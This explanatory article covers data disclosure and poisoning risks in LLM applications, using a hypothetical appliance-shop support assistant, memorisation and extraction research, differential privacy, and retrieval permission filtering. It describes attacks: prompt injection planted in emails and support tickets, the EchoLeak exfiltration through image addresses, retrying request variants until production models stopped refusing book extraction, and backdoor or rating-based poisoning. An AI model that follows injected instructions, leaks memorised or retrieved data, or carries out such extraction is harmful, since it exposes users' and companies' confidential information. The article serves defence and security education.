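# Sensitive information disclosure and data poisoning in LLM applications

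## What are disclosure and poisoning in an LLM application?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes some text and produces words likely to come next. With suitable training, it can answer questions this way. An LLM application is a product that combines such a model with instructions, data sources, tools, storage and a user interface. Sensitive information disclosure occurs when the application exposes confidential or personal data to someone who has no right to it. Data poisoning occurs when someone adds or alters data that the model learns from or retrieves, so that the model behaves as that person wants.

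### The parts of an application

A company that sells household appliances online might run a support assistant on its website, using a model it rents from a supplier. The company's engineers have written an ordinary program that prepares the model's input and handles its replies. When a customer asks why her replacement dishwasher has not arrived, the program looks up her record in the customer database, searches a store of documents (manuals, the refund policy, some internal notes on known faults) for relevant passages, and fetches any notes it saved from her earlier visits. It pastes all of this under the company's own instructions and sends the result to the model as one long text. That text is the context, which is everything the model receives for one answer. The program displays the model's reply above thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and saves a copy of the whole exchange in a log.

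Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sketched an architecture for company chatbots with much the same parts: an orchestration library, a model, documents, a database, the web, and external applications that can send email or trigger other software. If the support assistant can issue refunds, it also has an external application of this kind.

An answer can draw only on the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and on the context. A record in the customer database cannot appear in a reply unless it was in the training data or the context.

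### Where data enters

The supplier first pre-trains the model on a very large body of text, much of it from the public web, to teach it general language. The company that later rents the model does not help choose this text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples of the job, here perhaps a few thousand old support tickets with the replies that staff wrote. Preference tuning uses judgements of answers to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons can supply these judgements.

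These three stages all change the model's weights, and the weights hold no record of which user may see what information. Models also memorise some of their training text, and are more likely to memorise text from late in training, according to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025).

Retrieval does not change the model's weights. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the program splits each document into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the customer's question the same way and puts the passages with the closest embeddings into the context. Unless the engineers add another check, the program selects passages only by closeness of meaning, so it may retrieve an internal note about a faulty batch because the note matches the question well. SC Media, in an article made with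 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, warns that an attacker in a shared system may be able to infer things about another customer's documents even where authentication is in place.

Memory is a store of notes that the program saves from one conversation and adds to the context of later ones. The model usually writes these notes from whatever is in its context, so a sentence from an uploaded file can end up in memory as easily as one the customer typed.

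Logs hold the questions, the retrieved passages and the answers. Respan (2026), a testing-tool vendor that summarises OWASP's current guidance, lists logs, telemetry, embeddings and the arguments a model passes to tools as channels for disclosure, alongside the visible reply. Logs are also an obvious source of new training examples, and using them this way sends their contents back to the earlier stages.

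| Stage | Who can write to it | Who may see what comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Anyone whose text reaches the supplier's corpus, including strangers who edit public web pages | Users of every product that runs on the model |
| Fine-tuning | Staff and data vendors who pick the examples; customers who wrote the tickets | Every user of the tuned model |
| Preference tuning | Paid raters; any customer who clicks a thumb | Every user of the tuned model |
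| Retrieval | Staff with edit rights; manufacturers who send manuals; customers who upload files | Anyone whose question matches the passage, unless the program checks permissions |
| Memory | The customer; the author of any other text in the context when the program saved the note | The same customer later; other customers if the store mixes them up |
| Logs | Every user, simply by using the assistant | Engineers, analysts and outside monitoring firms; future users, if the logs become training data |

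A customer with no special privileges appears in nearly every row of the middle column, and may also appear in the first column if she has posted a product review.

### Confidentiality and integrity

Security specialists classify failures by the property they break. Disclosure breaks confidentiality, the property that only authorised people can see the data. Poisoning breaks integrity, the property that only authorised people can change the data and, through it, the system's behaviour.

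MITRE, which keeps a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the general form of disclosure as exposure of sensitive information to an actor "not explicitly authorized" to have it. Because authorization must be explicit, someone has to decide who is entitled to which information before anyone can call an answer a leak. For an LLM application, that decision is the data access boundary, which specifies what data the application can read, for which user, under whose permissions, and where that data may go.

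Suppose the support program queries the customer database through its own account, which can read every row. The boundary then includes every customer, even if the instructions at the top of the context tell the model to discuss only the person who is asking. If the program instead uses that person's login to fetch a single row, the boundary includes only that row. OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* says that instructions about which data to return can help, but that the model may not always follow them and an attacker may bypass them.

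Sources differ on what counts as poisoning. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* calls it an integrity attack that targets pre-training, fine-tuning and embedding data. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) places it mainly in pre-training and fine-tuning, and uses other terms for what happens after deployment. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds preference tuning, retrieval documents, memory updates, tool descriptions and benchmark construction. According to Respan, OWASP's 2026 text also takes a broader view, in which poisoning can happen wherever an application ingests, transforms, retrieves or reuses data.

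The wider definition suits the support assistant better, because a false refund policy in the document store misleads customers even if no one retrains the model. But this definition blurs the useful difference between a bad document, which a company can delete in a minute, and a bad training example, whose effect stays in the weights after someone deletes its source file.

An attacker may poison data to stop a system working properly for its users, rather than to produce a particular behaviour. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), classes attacks with this aim as availability violations, and lists data poisoning under both these and integrity violations.

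### One pipeline, both failures

A company uses a feedback pipeline to collect and filter ratings, conversations and usage records, then update a model or its stored data with them. For example, a customer tells a shop's assistant that her card was charged twice, and includes her full address and order history to speed things up. The assistant resolves the problem and she clicks thumbs-up. That night, a script copies her conversation into the next fine-tuning set because it has a good rating. Months later, a stranger asks the tuned model about a double charge, and it may repeat part of her address.

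Suppose a second customer writes a message, and rates the answer, so that the model will learn to recommend a particular repair firm. His message goes through the same log, script and training run as the first customer's, but it causes a different harm and needs a different filter. Software that strips out addresses would leave his message unchanged, and a check for manipulation would not flag hers. Whether ordinary users' ratings can change a model's behavior this way is an empirical question, but the route exists wherever a company trains on what its customers send.

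Disclosure and poisoning can overlap. OWASP's 2025 entry on poisoning includes the example of users who unknowingly enter sensitive or proprietary information that later outputs could expose. This case involves no attacker, and the harm is disclosure. Vassilev and colleagues classify backdoor poisoning, which trains a model to misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears in its input, as both an integrity violation and a privacy compromise. An attacker can also use poisoning deliberately to cause disclosure. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) concerns poisoning as a way to extract proprietary data from a model that learns from many contributors.

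### Prompt injection

An attacker can also work through the context, without waiting for a training run. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. The term dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the problem to how developers build the context. They combine their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the reply as if a robust boundary had separated the two, though current models enforce no such boundary. In the support assistant, the company's rules, the customer's question and the text of her uploaded warranty claim all arrive in one stream, so the model may follow a sentence in the claim that is phrased as an instruction.

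The post's title compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can reliably prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately so that the text can never run. Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo told ReversingLabs that nothing equivalent exists for a context window, so each countermeasure reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports that David C doubts anyone will ever fully mitigate the problem. He advises developers to think of the model as a "confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority, and to limit what a tricked model can do.

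Injection is a technique that can cause either failure. Vassilev and colleagues list it under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. It can make the assistant reveal a record, which is disclosure, or save a false note to memory, which is poisoning by the wider definition. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) points out that an injection in persistent memory or a document store affects every later interaction that reads from it. Poisoning can also happen without injection, as when a planted manual gives a wrong returns address but contains no instruction to the model.

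### How OWASP ranks the two risks

Practitioners in this area most readily cite OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. The current edition, published on August 3, 2026, ranks prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second, and data and model poisoning fifth (OWASP, 2026). By Respan's mapping, the 2023 list ranked poisoning third and disclosure sixth. The 2025 edition ranked disclosure second and poisoning fourth.

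Earlier editions were based on a vote among practitioners. For 2026, the project also gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs that its classifiers found 6,639 of them detailed enough to sort. The vote carries 75% of the weight and the incidents 25%. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* reports that the project leads chose this split because they did not want "one noisy year of data" to overturn practitioners' judgement.

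The most instructive disagreement between the expert vote and the incident data was over prompt injection, which would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but it makes the incident data weaker evidence, because a low count could also mean that the attack is rare or that it succeeds without anyone noticing. OWASP relied on expert judgement to conclude that the defences were working, although the incident data was meant to test that judgement.

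The third reading deserves the most attention for poisoning. People tend to notice disclosure, as when a customer sees a stranger's name in a reply and complains. According to OWASP's 2025 entry, a backdoor may leave a model's behaviour unchanged until its trigger appears, which makes it hard to test for. A company can't report poisoning to a public database if it never discovers it. So the gap between second place and fifth is weak evidence about which risk is greater. Poisoning's drop from fourth to fifth means even less, because excessive agency (giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs) rose from sixth to third and pushed both supply-chain risk and poisoning down a place.

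Disclosure's rank has better support. Infosecurity Magazine reports that practitioners' perception and the recorded incidents correspond closely for disclosure. Invicti calls it the one entry where the two fully agree, although a supporter of the project gives excessive agency as the clearest case of agreement in OWASP's (2026) press release. Either way, recorded incidents made up a quarter of the score, and for disclosure they agreed with the vote.

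A risk's position on the list is not a probability. The incident count can't be converted to a rate without a denominator, such as the number of applications in use or conversations they handle. A general ranking also can't reflect how one product works. If the appliance company never trains on customer conversations, its thumbs buttons cannot poison its model, however high poisoning ranks. Disclosure may well be its largest problem if its assistant reads customer records through an account with access to all of them.

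The list also covers the model only as a component of an application. Once a model can call tools and keep memory between sessions, the risk falls under a separate OWASP list for agents, according to a note by the project leads quoted in Help Net Security. The support assistant already has this memory, and if it could issue refunds it would also have a tool, so its owners would need to read both lists.

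## How does a model give away data it was trained on?

A support assistant can include a customer's address in an answer even if no search or database lookup put it in the context. In that case the address came from the model's weights, probably because an old ticket or web page in the training data contained it.

### Why training stores some text word for word

During training, the model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually follows more probable, which reduces the loss, −Σ log p(next token | the tokens before it). For most text, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to learn general patterns, such as grammar or how refund letters usually end. But no general pattern predicts a random order number, so the loss there falls only if those particular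 digits become more probable after those particular words. With enough such training, the model will reproduce them.

A model can memorise and reveal a detail that appears in only one sentence of its training data. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added a sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news, and trained a small network on the result. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the network supplied the rest. It had only about 600,000 weights, too few to store the whole dataset. They stopped training when its predictions on unseen text were at their best, so the usual explanation for memorisation, training for too long, did not apply.

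Repetition makes memorisation much more likely. When Carlini and colleagues inserted a secret once into a translation model's training data, the secret became about 1,000 times more likely than chance. After four insertions, the model had memorised it completely. Larger models also memorise more. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models and searched for runs of at least 50 tokens that matched known training text. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights produced about 811,000 distinct memorised sequences, and the version with 6.9 billion weights produced about 1.28 million.

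The order of the training data matters too. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) found in *Unmasking the Secret Code* that a secret seen a few times very late in fine-tuning could leave a stronger trace than one repeated far more often early on.

The same OpenAI researchers found that memorization also depends on whether the model could have worked the secret out from its input. They trained models to rewrite rough emails and put a four-digit code in each finished version. If the rough email also contained the code, the model learned to copy it. Even after many repetitions, it could not later recall the code from an email that lacked it. If the code was blanked out of the rough email, the model could not copy it but could learn it.

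### Measuring memorisation with a planted secret

These experiments use canaries, which are unique fake secrets that a tester plants in the training data. Because the tester knows what went in and how often, she can measure what comes out. Carlini and colleagues proposed a measure called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

To find the rank, the tester has the trained model score every possible secret of the same form and sorts them from most to least probable. One canary was the sentence "The random number is 281265017". Nine digits allow 10⁹ possibilities, and log₂(10⁹) is about 29.9. The canary ranked first, and log₂(1) is 0, so its exposure was 29.9 − 0, or about 30 bits, the maximum for a secret of that size. If it had ranked thousandth, its exposure would have been about 20 bits, because log₂(1,000) is about 10. Each extra bit of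 exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when trying candidates in the model's order.

An ordinary user may not see a secret even if its exposure is high. In this experiment, the canary began with 2, but the most probable digit after the opening words was 0, so a model that always picked the most probable next character would have got the first digit wrong. An attacker who could compare the probabilities of whole numbers would still have found the canary, because the model gave it about 15 times the probability of the next most likely number.

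Google used the method on Smart Compose, a feature that suggests how to finish sentences and was trained on the emails of millions of users. Even a canary inserted 10,000 times into a billion word sequences of training data reached an exposure of only 10. Canaries that appeared once in a billion sequences showed no sign of memorisation.

A reassuring result like this applies only to the test that produced it. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3-1.7B, on canaries that appeared between 2 and 64 times, and those that appeared twice scored well above the baseline. When they trained it again with every canary appearing twice, the difference from the baseline disappeared, even though only the other canaries had changed. So a company that plants a few rare canaries and finds nothing could be wrong to conclude that its customers' rare details are safe.

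### Extraction and membership inference

Extraction attacks recover training text from a model, while membership inference attacks test whether a text the attacker already has was in the training set. Membership inference reveals only one fact, but it can matter. If a company trained a model on letters to a debt advice service, confirming that someone's letter was among them reveals that the person asked for help.

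Extracting memorised text from a model also shows that the text was in its training data, because a model cannot have memorised text it never saw. However, not all training text can be extracted. Membership inference tries to determine whether a given text was in the training data. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) notes, citing earlier research, that this often fails on large language models, and studies extraction instead.

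Extraction results also depend on what the attacker starts with. Nasr and colleagues call text extractable if someone without the training data can find a prompt that produces it, and discoverable if the model produces it when prompted with the text that precedes it in the training data. In tests with prompts of about 50 tokens, roughly 1% of the training data was discoverable in many models. Earlier attacks without the training data appeared to recover far less, mostly because researchers could not efficiently check whether an output was real training text. Nasr and colleagues searched the full training sets and found that these attacks had worked much better than anyone had verified.

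### Extraction from production models

In 2023, researchers tested gpt-3.5-turbo, then a model behind ChatGPT. When prompted normally, it seemed to have memorised almost nothing. But a prompt that pushed it out of its chat style and into producing text like raw web pages made it give out training data 150 times as often. For about $200, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 examples, which they confirmed against nine terabytes of public web text. The attack did not work on the other production models they tried, but it showed that training a model to behave as a polite assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

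*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026) tested four newer systems in August and September 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply was close enough to the book's text, a script kept asking for more until the model refused, the model reached the end, or the script hit a fixed limit on requests. Gemini and Grok complied at once. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent random variations of the request until one worked.

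They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, in the right order, as a share of the whole book. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs recovered 95.8% from Claude (at a cost of about $120), 76.8% from Gemini ($2.44), 70.3% from Grok ($8.16), and 4.0%, or about 3,200 words, from GPT-4.1, which stopped after the first chapter. As a control, they tried a novel published after all four models had finished training, and every model failed at the first step.

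These figures can't be used to rank the four products, because the settings differed between models and each figure comes from the single run that recovered most. The researchers also chose mainly books that another model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised heavily, and even so most attempts recovered 10% or less. For a company worried about customer records, a larger limitation is that a famous novel is widely available in common training collections, while a customer's address may appear in only one support ticket. The study shows that the safeguards on production models did not reliably stop them from outputting memorised text, but it doesn't estimate how often models memorise text that appears only once.

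### How one person's data exposes another's

Borkar and colleagues studied text that appears only once. They inserted unique email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of a bankrupt company's email, into Wikipedia articles and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion weights) on the result. They then prompted each version of the model with 25,000 short snippets of ordinary web text and searched its output for the planted addresses.

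Some addresses came out only later in training, after the model had processed similar text, usually text containing the same names. The researchers call this assisted memorisation, and it accounted for up to a third of what they extracted. When they removed all text sharing a name with 177 of these addresses from the later training data and retrained the model, only 10 of the 177 still appeared. So a company may test its model and find no leaks, then fine-tune it on new tickets and cause it to reveal an address from older ones.

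Adding people had a similar effect. The team trained ten models on growing shares of the addresses, each set containing all of the previous one. They could extract 57 addresses from a model trained on half of them and 283 from a model trained on all of them. The extra data explains only part of this increase, because addresses from the earliest set also became as much as 7.5 times easier to extract as others were added. The team wasn't trying to cause leaks, but an attacker could add text for that purpose.

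The researchers also deleted every address they had extracted and retrained from the original model, but the same 25,000 snippets then drew out new addresses. It took four rounds before no more appeared. Chance variation between training runs did not explain this, because five models retrained on the complete data revealed fewer distinct addresses than those retrained after a removal. The newly exposed addresses had already been nearly extractable, judging by the probabilities the first model gave them.

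These effects may be larger or smaller in a modern assistant, because GPT-2-XL dates from 2019 and email addresses resemble one another more than most private facts do. But the researchers also found assisted memorisation in other models and datasets.

### Do fine-tuning and preference tuning memorise user data?

The appliance shop's overnight script copied well-rated conversations into a fine-tuning set. Companies can also use ratings in other ways, and the choice strongly affects how much text the model retains.

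In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a company first trains a separate reward model to score answers the way people rated them. The main model then writes its own answers to a set of prompts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The answers that people rated affect the main model only through these scores, which carry very little information about any particular text. Direct preference methods skip the reward model and train the main model on the rated answers themselves.

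*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) compared these routes using about 6,500 short Python programs written by another model. Some of the programs had invented file paths containing people's names added to them, as a stand-in for personal data. A program counted as memorised only if a model trained on it completed it almost exactly and a comparison model that had not seen it did not.

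| How the data entered training | Model | Whole examples memorised | File paths with names reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference method (IPO) | Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Direct preference method (IPO) | Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The prompts used in reinforcement learning were also fairly safe, since the model memorised fewer than 0.5% of them after 70 passes. Pappu and colleagues conclude that a company with sensitive ratings should prefer RLHF to a direct method. The result for whole examples supports this conclusion, although they ran the two methods on different models, which may explain some of the gap. The result for file paths supports it less well, because the direct method reproduced almost none of them. The direct method they tested was IPO,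 which may not behave exactly like the more popular DPO.

Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning does not fully remove what the model memorised. Of 319 programs memorised in fine-tuning, 43% to 47% remained memorised afterwards. Reproduction of the file paths depended more on how far training let the model drift from its starting point. Before reinforcement learning, the model reproduced them in 54.8% of completions. That figure did not change under the tightest limit on drift, and it fell to 12.6% under the loosest.

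The reward model can also memorise its training data. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a reward model repeatedly on different subsets of two public collections of human ratings, and checked how much better it judged each pair of answers when that pair had been in its training data. It memorised mostly easy pairs, where the raters' preference was strong, along with quirks of the dataset. In one collection it had picked up on raters with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second recruitment drive. Verhoeven and colleagues did not try to extract text, but their result is a reason to treat a reward model trained on customers' ratings as sensitive, even if the assistant built with it doesn't repeat any training data.

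The overnight script is among the riskier choices for the appliance shop. If the shop used the same ratings only to train a reward model, the assistant would probably memorize much less of the customers' text.

### Deduplication, scrubbing and unlearning

Repetition drives memorisation, so removing repeated copies from the training data should reduce it, and earlier studies found that it does. However, Nasr and colleagues found that Pythia models trained on deduplicated data gave out slightly more memorised text than ordinary ones, about 1.31 million distinct sequences against 1.28 million at the larger model size. These totals don't show whether deduplication protected the particular passages that had been repeated. Deduplication also doesn't help someone whose address appears only once, as every address in the Enron experiment did.

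Scrubbing means removing personal details before training. Software can find most phone numbers and email addresses by their format, but Borkar and colleagues note that filters miss some and that some uses, such as healthcare, need the details. Trade secrets have no standard format to search for. The OpenAI canary experiments also suggest that scrubbing could backfire. If a filter removes an account number from a customer's message but misses it in the staff member's reply, the fine-tuning example has a blank in the input and the number in the answer, which is the arrangement that taught models to recall a secret. Nobody seems to have tested this with a real scrubbing tool, but it would be easy to check for numbers that remain in only the input or only the answer.

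Unlearning aims to remove data from a model after training. The most thorough method is to delete the data and retrain. When Borkar and colleagues did this, it worked for the people whose data they removed, but each removal exposed new addresses from the remaining data. Because retraining is expensive, researchers have also proposed approximate methods that alter the existing model. Borkar and colleagues leave open whether these have the same side effect. A company that retrains after a deletion request should therefore repeat its extraction tests for the remaining customers as well as the one who left.

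### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these remedies that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one piece of training data can change the finished model. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in a single unit of data, M the (random) training procedure, and S any set of possible results. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

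Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In words, including one unit can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and when ε and δ are both 0, the unit makes no difference. What the guarantee means depends on the unit, which the formula doesn't specify. It could be a sentence, a document or everything a person ever wrote.

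To train this way, the program computes the weight change from each example, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. The shrinking limits how far any single example can move the weights, and the noise hides the effect that remains.

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-weight Google model like this from the start, with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, an outcome with a 1% chance when a given unit is absent has at most about a 7.4% chance when that unit is present. For a random nine-digit number that appears in only one unit, an attacker's chance of guessing it in one try rises from one in a billion to at most about 7.5 in a billion. They also tested the model directly by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, and found no case in which it completed the next 50, even approximately.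 Every earlier Gemma model they compared had memorised a detectable amount.

The unit in this guarantee is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly a page or two of text, and repeated sequences count as separate units. The training mix could include the same document up to seven times, and a longer document could spread over several sequences. For a secret in seven sequences, the general rule for groups multiplies ε by seven, which raises the bound to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, too high to give much protection. The real risk may be far lower, as the memorisation test suggests, but the formal guarantee covers a single sequence rather than all the text about a person. A company fine-tuning on support tickets would want the unit to be everything from one customer.

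Private training reduces a model's quality considerably. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, VaultGemma scored 11.2 against 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. On ARC-E, a set of easy science questions, it scored 51.8 against 71.3. Sinha and colleagues judged it about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier, such as GPT-2. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the data and methods of the older Gemma 2.

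*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models (2026)* compares the same three models on FactScore, which measures the share of claims in a model's writing that a reference source supports. On AI topics, VaultGemma averaged 43.2%, against 51.9% for Gemma 3 and 27.7% for GPT-2. On science topics, it scored 39.5%, just above GPT-2's 39.1%.

A privacy guarantee also applies only to the training stage that used it. Sinha and colleagues warn against calling a model private when only its fine-tuning was private, since the pre-training text remains exposed. Likewise, if the appliance shop rented a model like VaultGemma and fine-tuned it on customer tickets in the ordinary way, the guarantee would protect the web pages used in pre-training but not the shop's customers.

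## How does an assistant disclose data it can read, and what prevents it?

An assistant can disclose customers' details even if the company kept them out of the model's weights by never training on them. Every time it answers, it puts customer records, documents and saved notes into the context, and any of that text can reach the wrong person. This often happens because the ordinary software around the model fetches too much or sends text to the wrong place.

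### Following one question through the assistant

When a customer asks the appliance shop's assistant why her replacement dishwasher leaks, the program must first establish who she is. If it takes her customer number from the web page without checking it against her login, she can enter someone else's number and read that person's orders.

An access check enforced only in the user interface gives no protection, because anyone can send requests straight to the server. Amazon Quick, a business assistant from Amazon's cloud division AWS, had this fault in early 2026. Administrators could bar staff from its chat agents, but only the user interface enforced the setting, according to Help Net Security's *Amazon Quick authorization bypass let users reach blocked AI chat agents* (2026). Jason Kao of Fog Security sent a request directly from an ordinary account and got a reply from an agent he had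 disabled. AWS finished the fix on March 12, eight days after he reported the fault. Kao's test showed that the check was missing but did not demonstrate data theft, since his prompt asked about mangoes. He saw no access across AWS accounts.

Next, the program looks up the customer's order and searches the document store. If it queries the database through its own service account, which can read every row, a faulty query can return another customer's order. The document store carries a similar risk if all customers' uploads share one index (the searchable collection of embeddings) and are separated only by a tag on each passage. A missing tag, or a search that doesn't filter by tag, can then expose one customer's text to another.

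Something like this may have happened at Sage, an accounting-software company, in January 2025. A customer who asked Sage Copilot for recent invoices got data from other customers' accounts, according to a source of The Register's quoted in Landymore's *Accounting Firm's AI Caught Telling Customers About Each Others' Financial Records*. Sage took the assistant offline for several hours. It said that a very small number of customers had seen "unrelated business information" and that no invoices had been exposed. The public reports don't give a cause.

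When an assistant sends someone unfamiliar personal details, it may be leaking another user's data or making the details up. Some Meta employees reported that Muse, the company's new assistant, had sent them unexplained personal details, including bank balances that one of them did not recognise. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests*, Reuters could not determine whether the financial details belonged to other users or were invented by the model. Meta said that many of the suspect messages were inventions. A record of what the program had put in the model's context could show whether the details came from another user's data.

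If the program searches with each person's own login instead of a service account, it cannot return files that person lacks permission to open, but it can still return files shared with them by mistake. NHS guidance warns that Microsoft's Copilot may show staff data that they can open but should not be able to, or did not know they could open. Some NHS organisations share a single Microsoft 365 installation, so a file that one of them marks public may appear in Copilot's answers to staff at another. A salary spreadsheet in a forgotten folder used to be fairly safe because nobody would look there, but a search by meaning finds it when someone asks about salaries.

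The program ranks the passages it found by how well they fit the question and puts the top few into the context, even if they are confidential. The customer sees only the model's reply, but that reply may reveal anything in the context, and she can ask the model to repeat or summarise what it received. Perez and Ribeiro identified this attack, called prompt leaking, in 2022 (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). A company should therefore keep passwords and other customers' details out of the context.

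The reply can also carry data to a third party. When a chat window displays an image, the browser requests it from a web address, and that address can contain text from the conversation. A tool call can send data more directly. Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni put an instruction in a support ticket on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to run help desks. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, the agent that read the ticket passed the instruction to other agents, which could read customer records and send email. ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working "as designed". It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default.

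### Filtering five passages by permission

Suppose the program asks the index for the five passages closest to the customer's question and gets these:

| Rank | Passage | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal note on a batch of faulty door seals | All staff |
| 2 | Another customer's complaint about a leaking door | That customer and the support team |
| 3 | Manual page on door seals | Everyone |
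| 4 | Draft settlement with the seal's manufacturer | The legal team |
| 5 | Refund policy | Everyone |

She may read only the manual page and the refund policy.

If the program filters before the search, the index ranks only the passages she may read. The manual page and the refund policy come first, followed by the next three permitted passages, perhaps including one on levelling the machine. The model receives these five passages and none of the closed ones, so no phrasing of her question and no injected instruction can extract the closed passages from this context.

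If the program filters after the search, it checks the five results against her permissions and drops three. This protects the contents of the closed passages equally well, provided the check happens before the program builds the context. But the model now has only two passages, and it would have had none if all five had been closed. The program can retrieve more results from the index to compensate. If two in five are usually open to her, it needs 12 or 13 to end up with five. It must also keep the unfiltered list out of its logs and off the screen. A message such as "5 results found, 2 shown" would reveal that the shop has confidential documents about leaking doors.

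Filtering before the search relies on a copy of the permissions stored in the index, which can be out of date. If a manager restricts access to a file at noon and the index updates at midnight, the file stays open to searches for twelve hours. The program can filter first and then check the few chosen passages against the original store, which takes five quick lookups. Neither check detects whether an attacker planted one of the permitted passages.

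The remaining option is to give the model all five passages and tell it to keep three of them secret, but nothing enforces that instruction. The model may also reveal a secret without quoting it. If it tells her to stop using the machine and ask for a new seal, she has learned most of what is in the internal note.

A rule from Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, makes the difficulty exact. Text derived from several sources is open only to people who may read every one of them. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, then

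R(answer) = R(passage 1) ∩ R(passage 2) ∩ … ∩ R(passage 5)

The legal team and the support team have no members in common, so R(answer) is empty for these five passages, and the shop could not properly show the answer to anyone, including its own staff. If the answer used only the two open passages, R(answer) would be everyone.

### EchoLeak

Permission filtering would not have stopped the best-known attack on a workplace assistant. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions from her emails, files and chats. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) let an outsider obtain some of that material by sending her a single email. The attack worked when she later asked Copilot something that caused it to retrieve the email, even if she had never opened it or clicked on anything.

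The email contained instructions that read like an ordinary business request to a colleague. When Copilot retrieved the email alongside internal material, the model followed the instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its reply. When the chat window tried to load the image, it sent those details to the attacker's server.

Reddy and Gujral explain how each of Microsoft's three defences against this failed. A classifier meant to detect injected instructions missed them as the email worded them. A filter that removed outside links from replies caught links written the usual way but missed those written another way. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that fetched other addresses on request, so it passed the data on.

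Copilot read only data that the employee could have read herself. The failure was in the last part of the data access boundary, which limits where the data may go. An outsider's text and the company's secrets were in the same context, and the reply could send data to the internet.

Aim Security built the attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the service in May. The details became public on June 11. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that its customers were unaffected. But a victim would have noticed at most a broken image, so a lack of complaints would be weak evidence of that on its own. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

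EchoLeak could steal data without the user clicking a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that also took data from a user's inbox, but only if the user clicked a link. Researchers found that flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it in July. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, but that claim is somewhat too broad, given the earlier flaw and the fact that nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a customer.

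Microsoft now lets administrators exclude external emails from the material Copilot draws on. This separates outsiders' text from internal data, but it also means Copilot cannot summarise a supplier's email. Other products have had similar flaws. TechRadar's *OpenAI patches flaw allowing silent data leakage from ChatGPT conversations* reports that OpenAI closed a hidden route for sending data out of ChatGPT on February 20, 2026.

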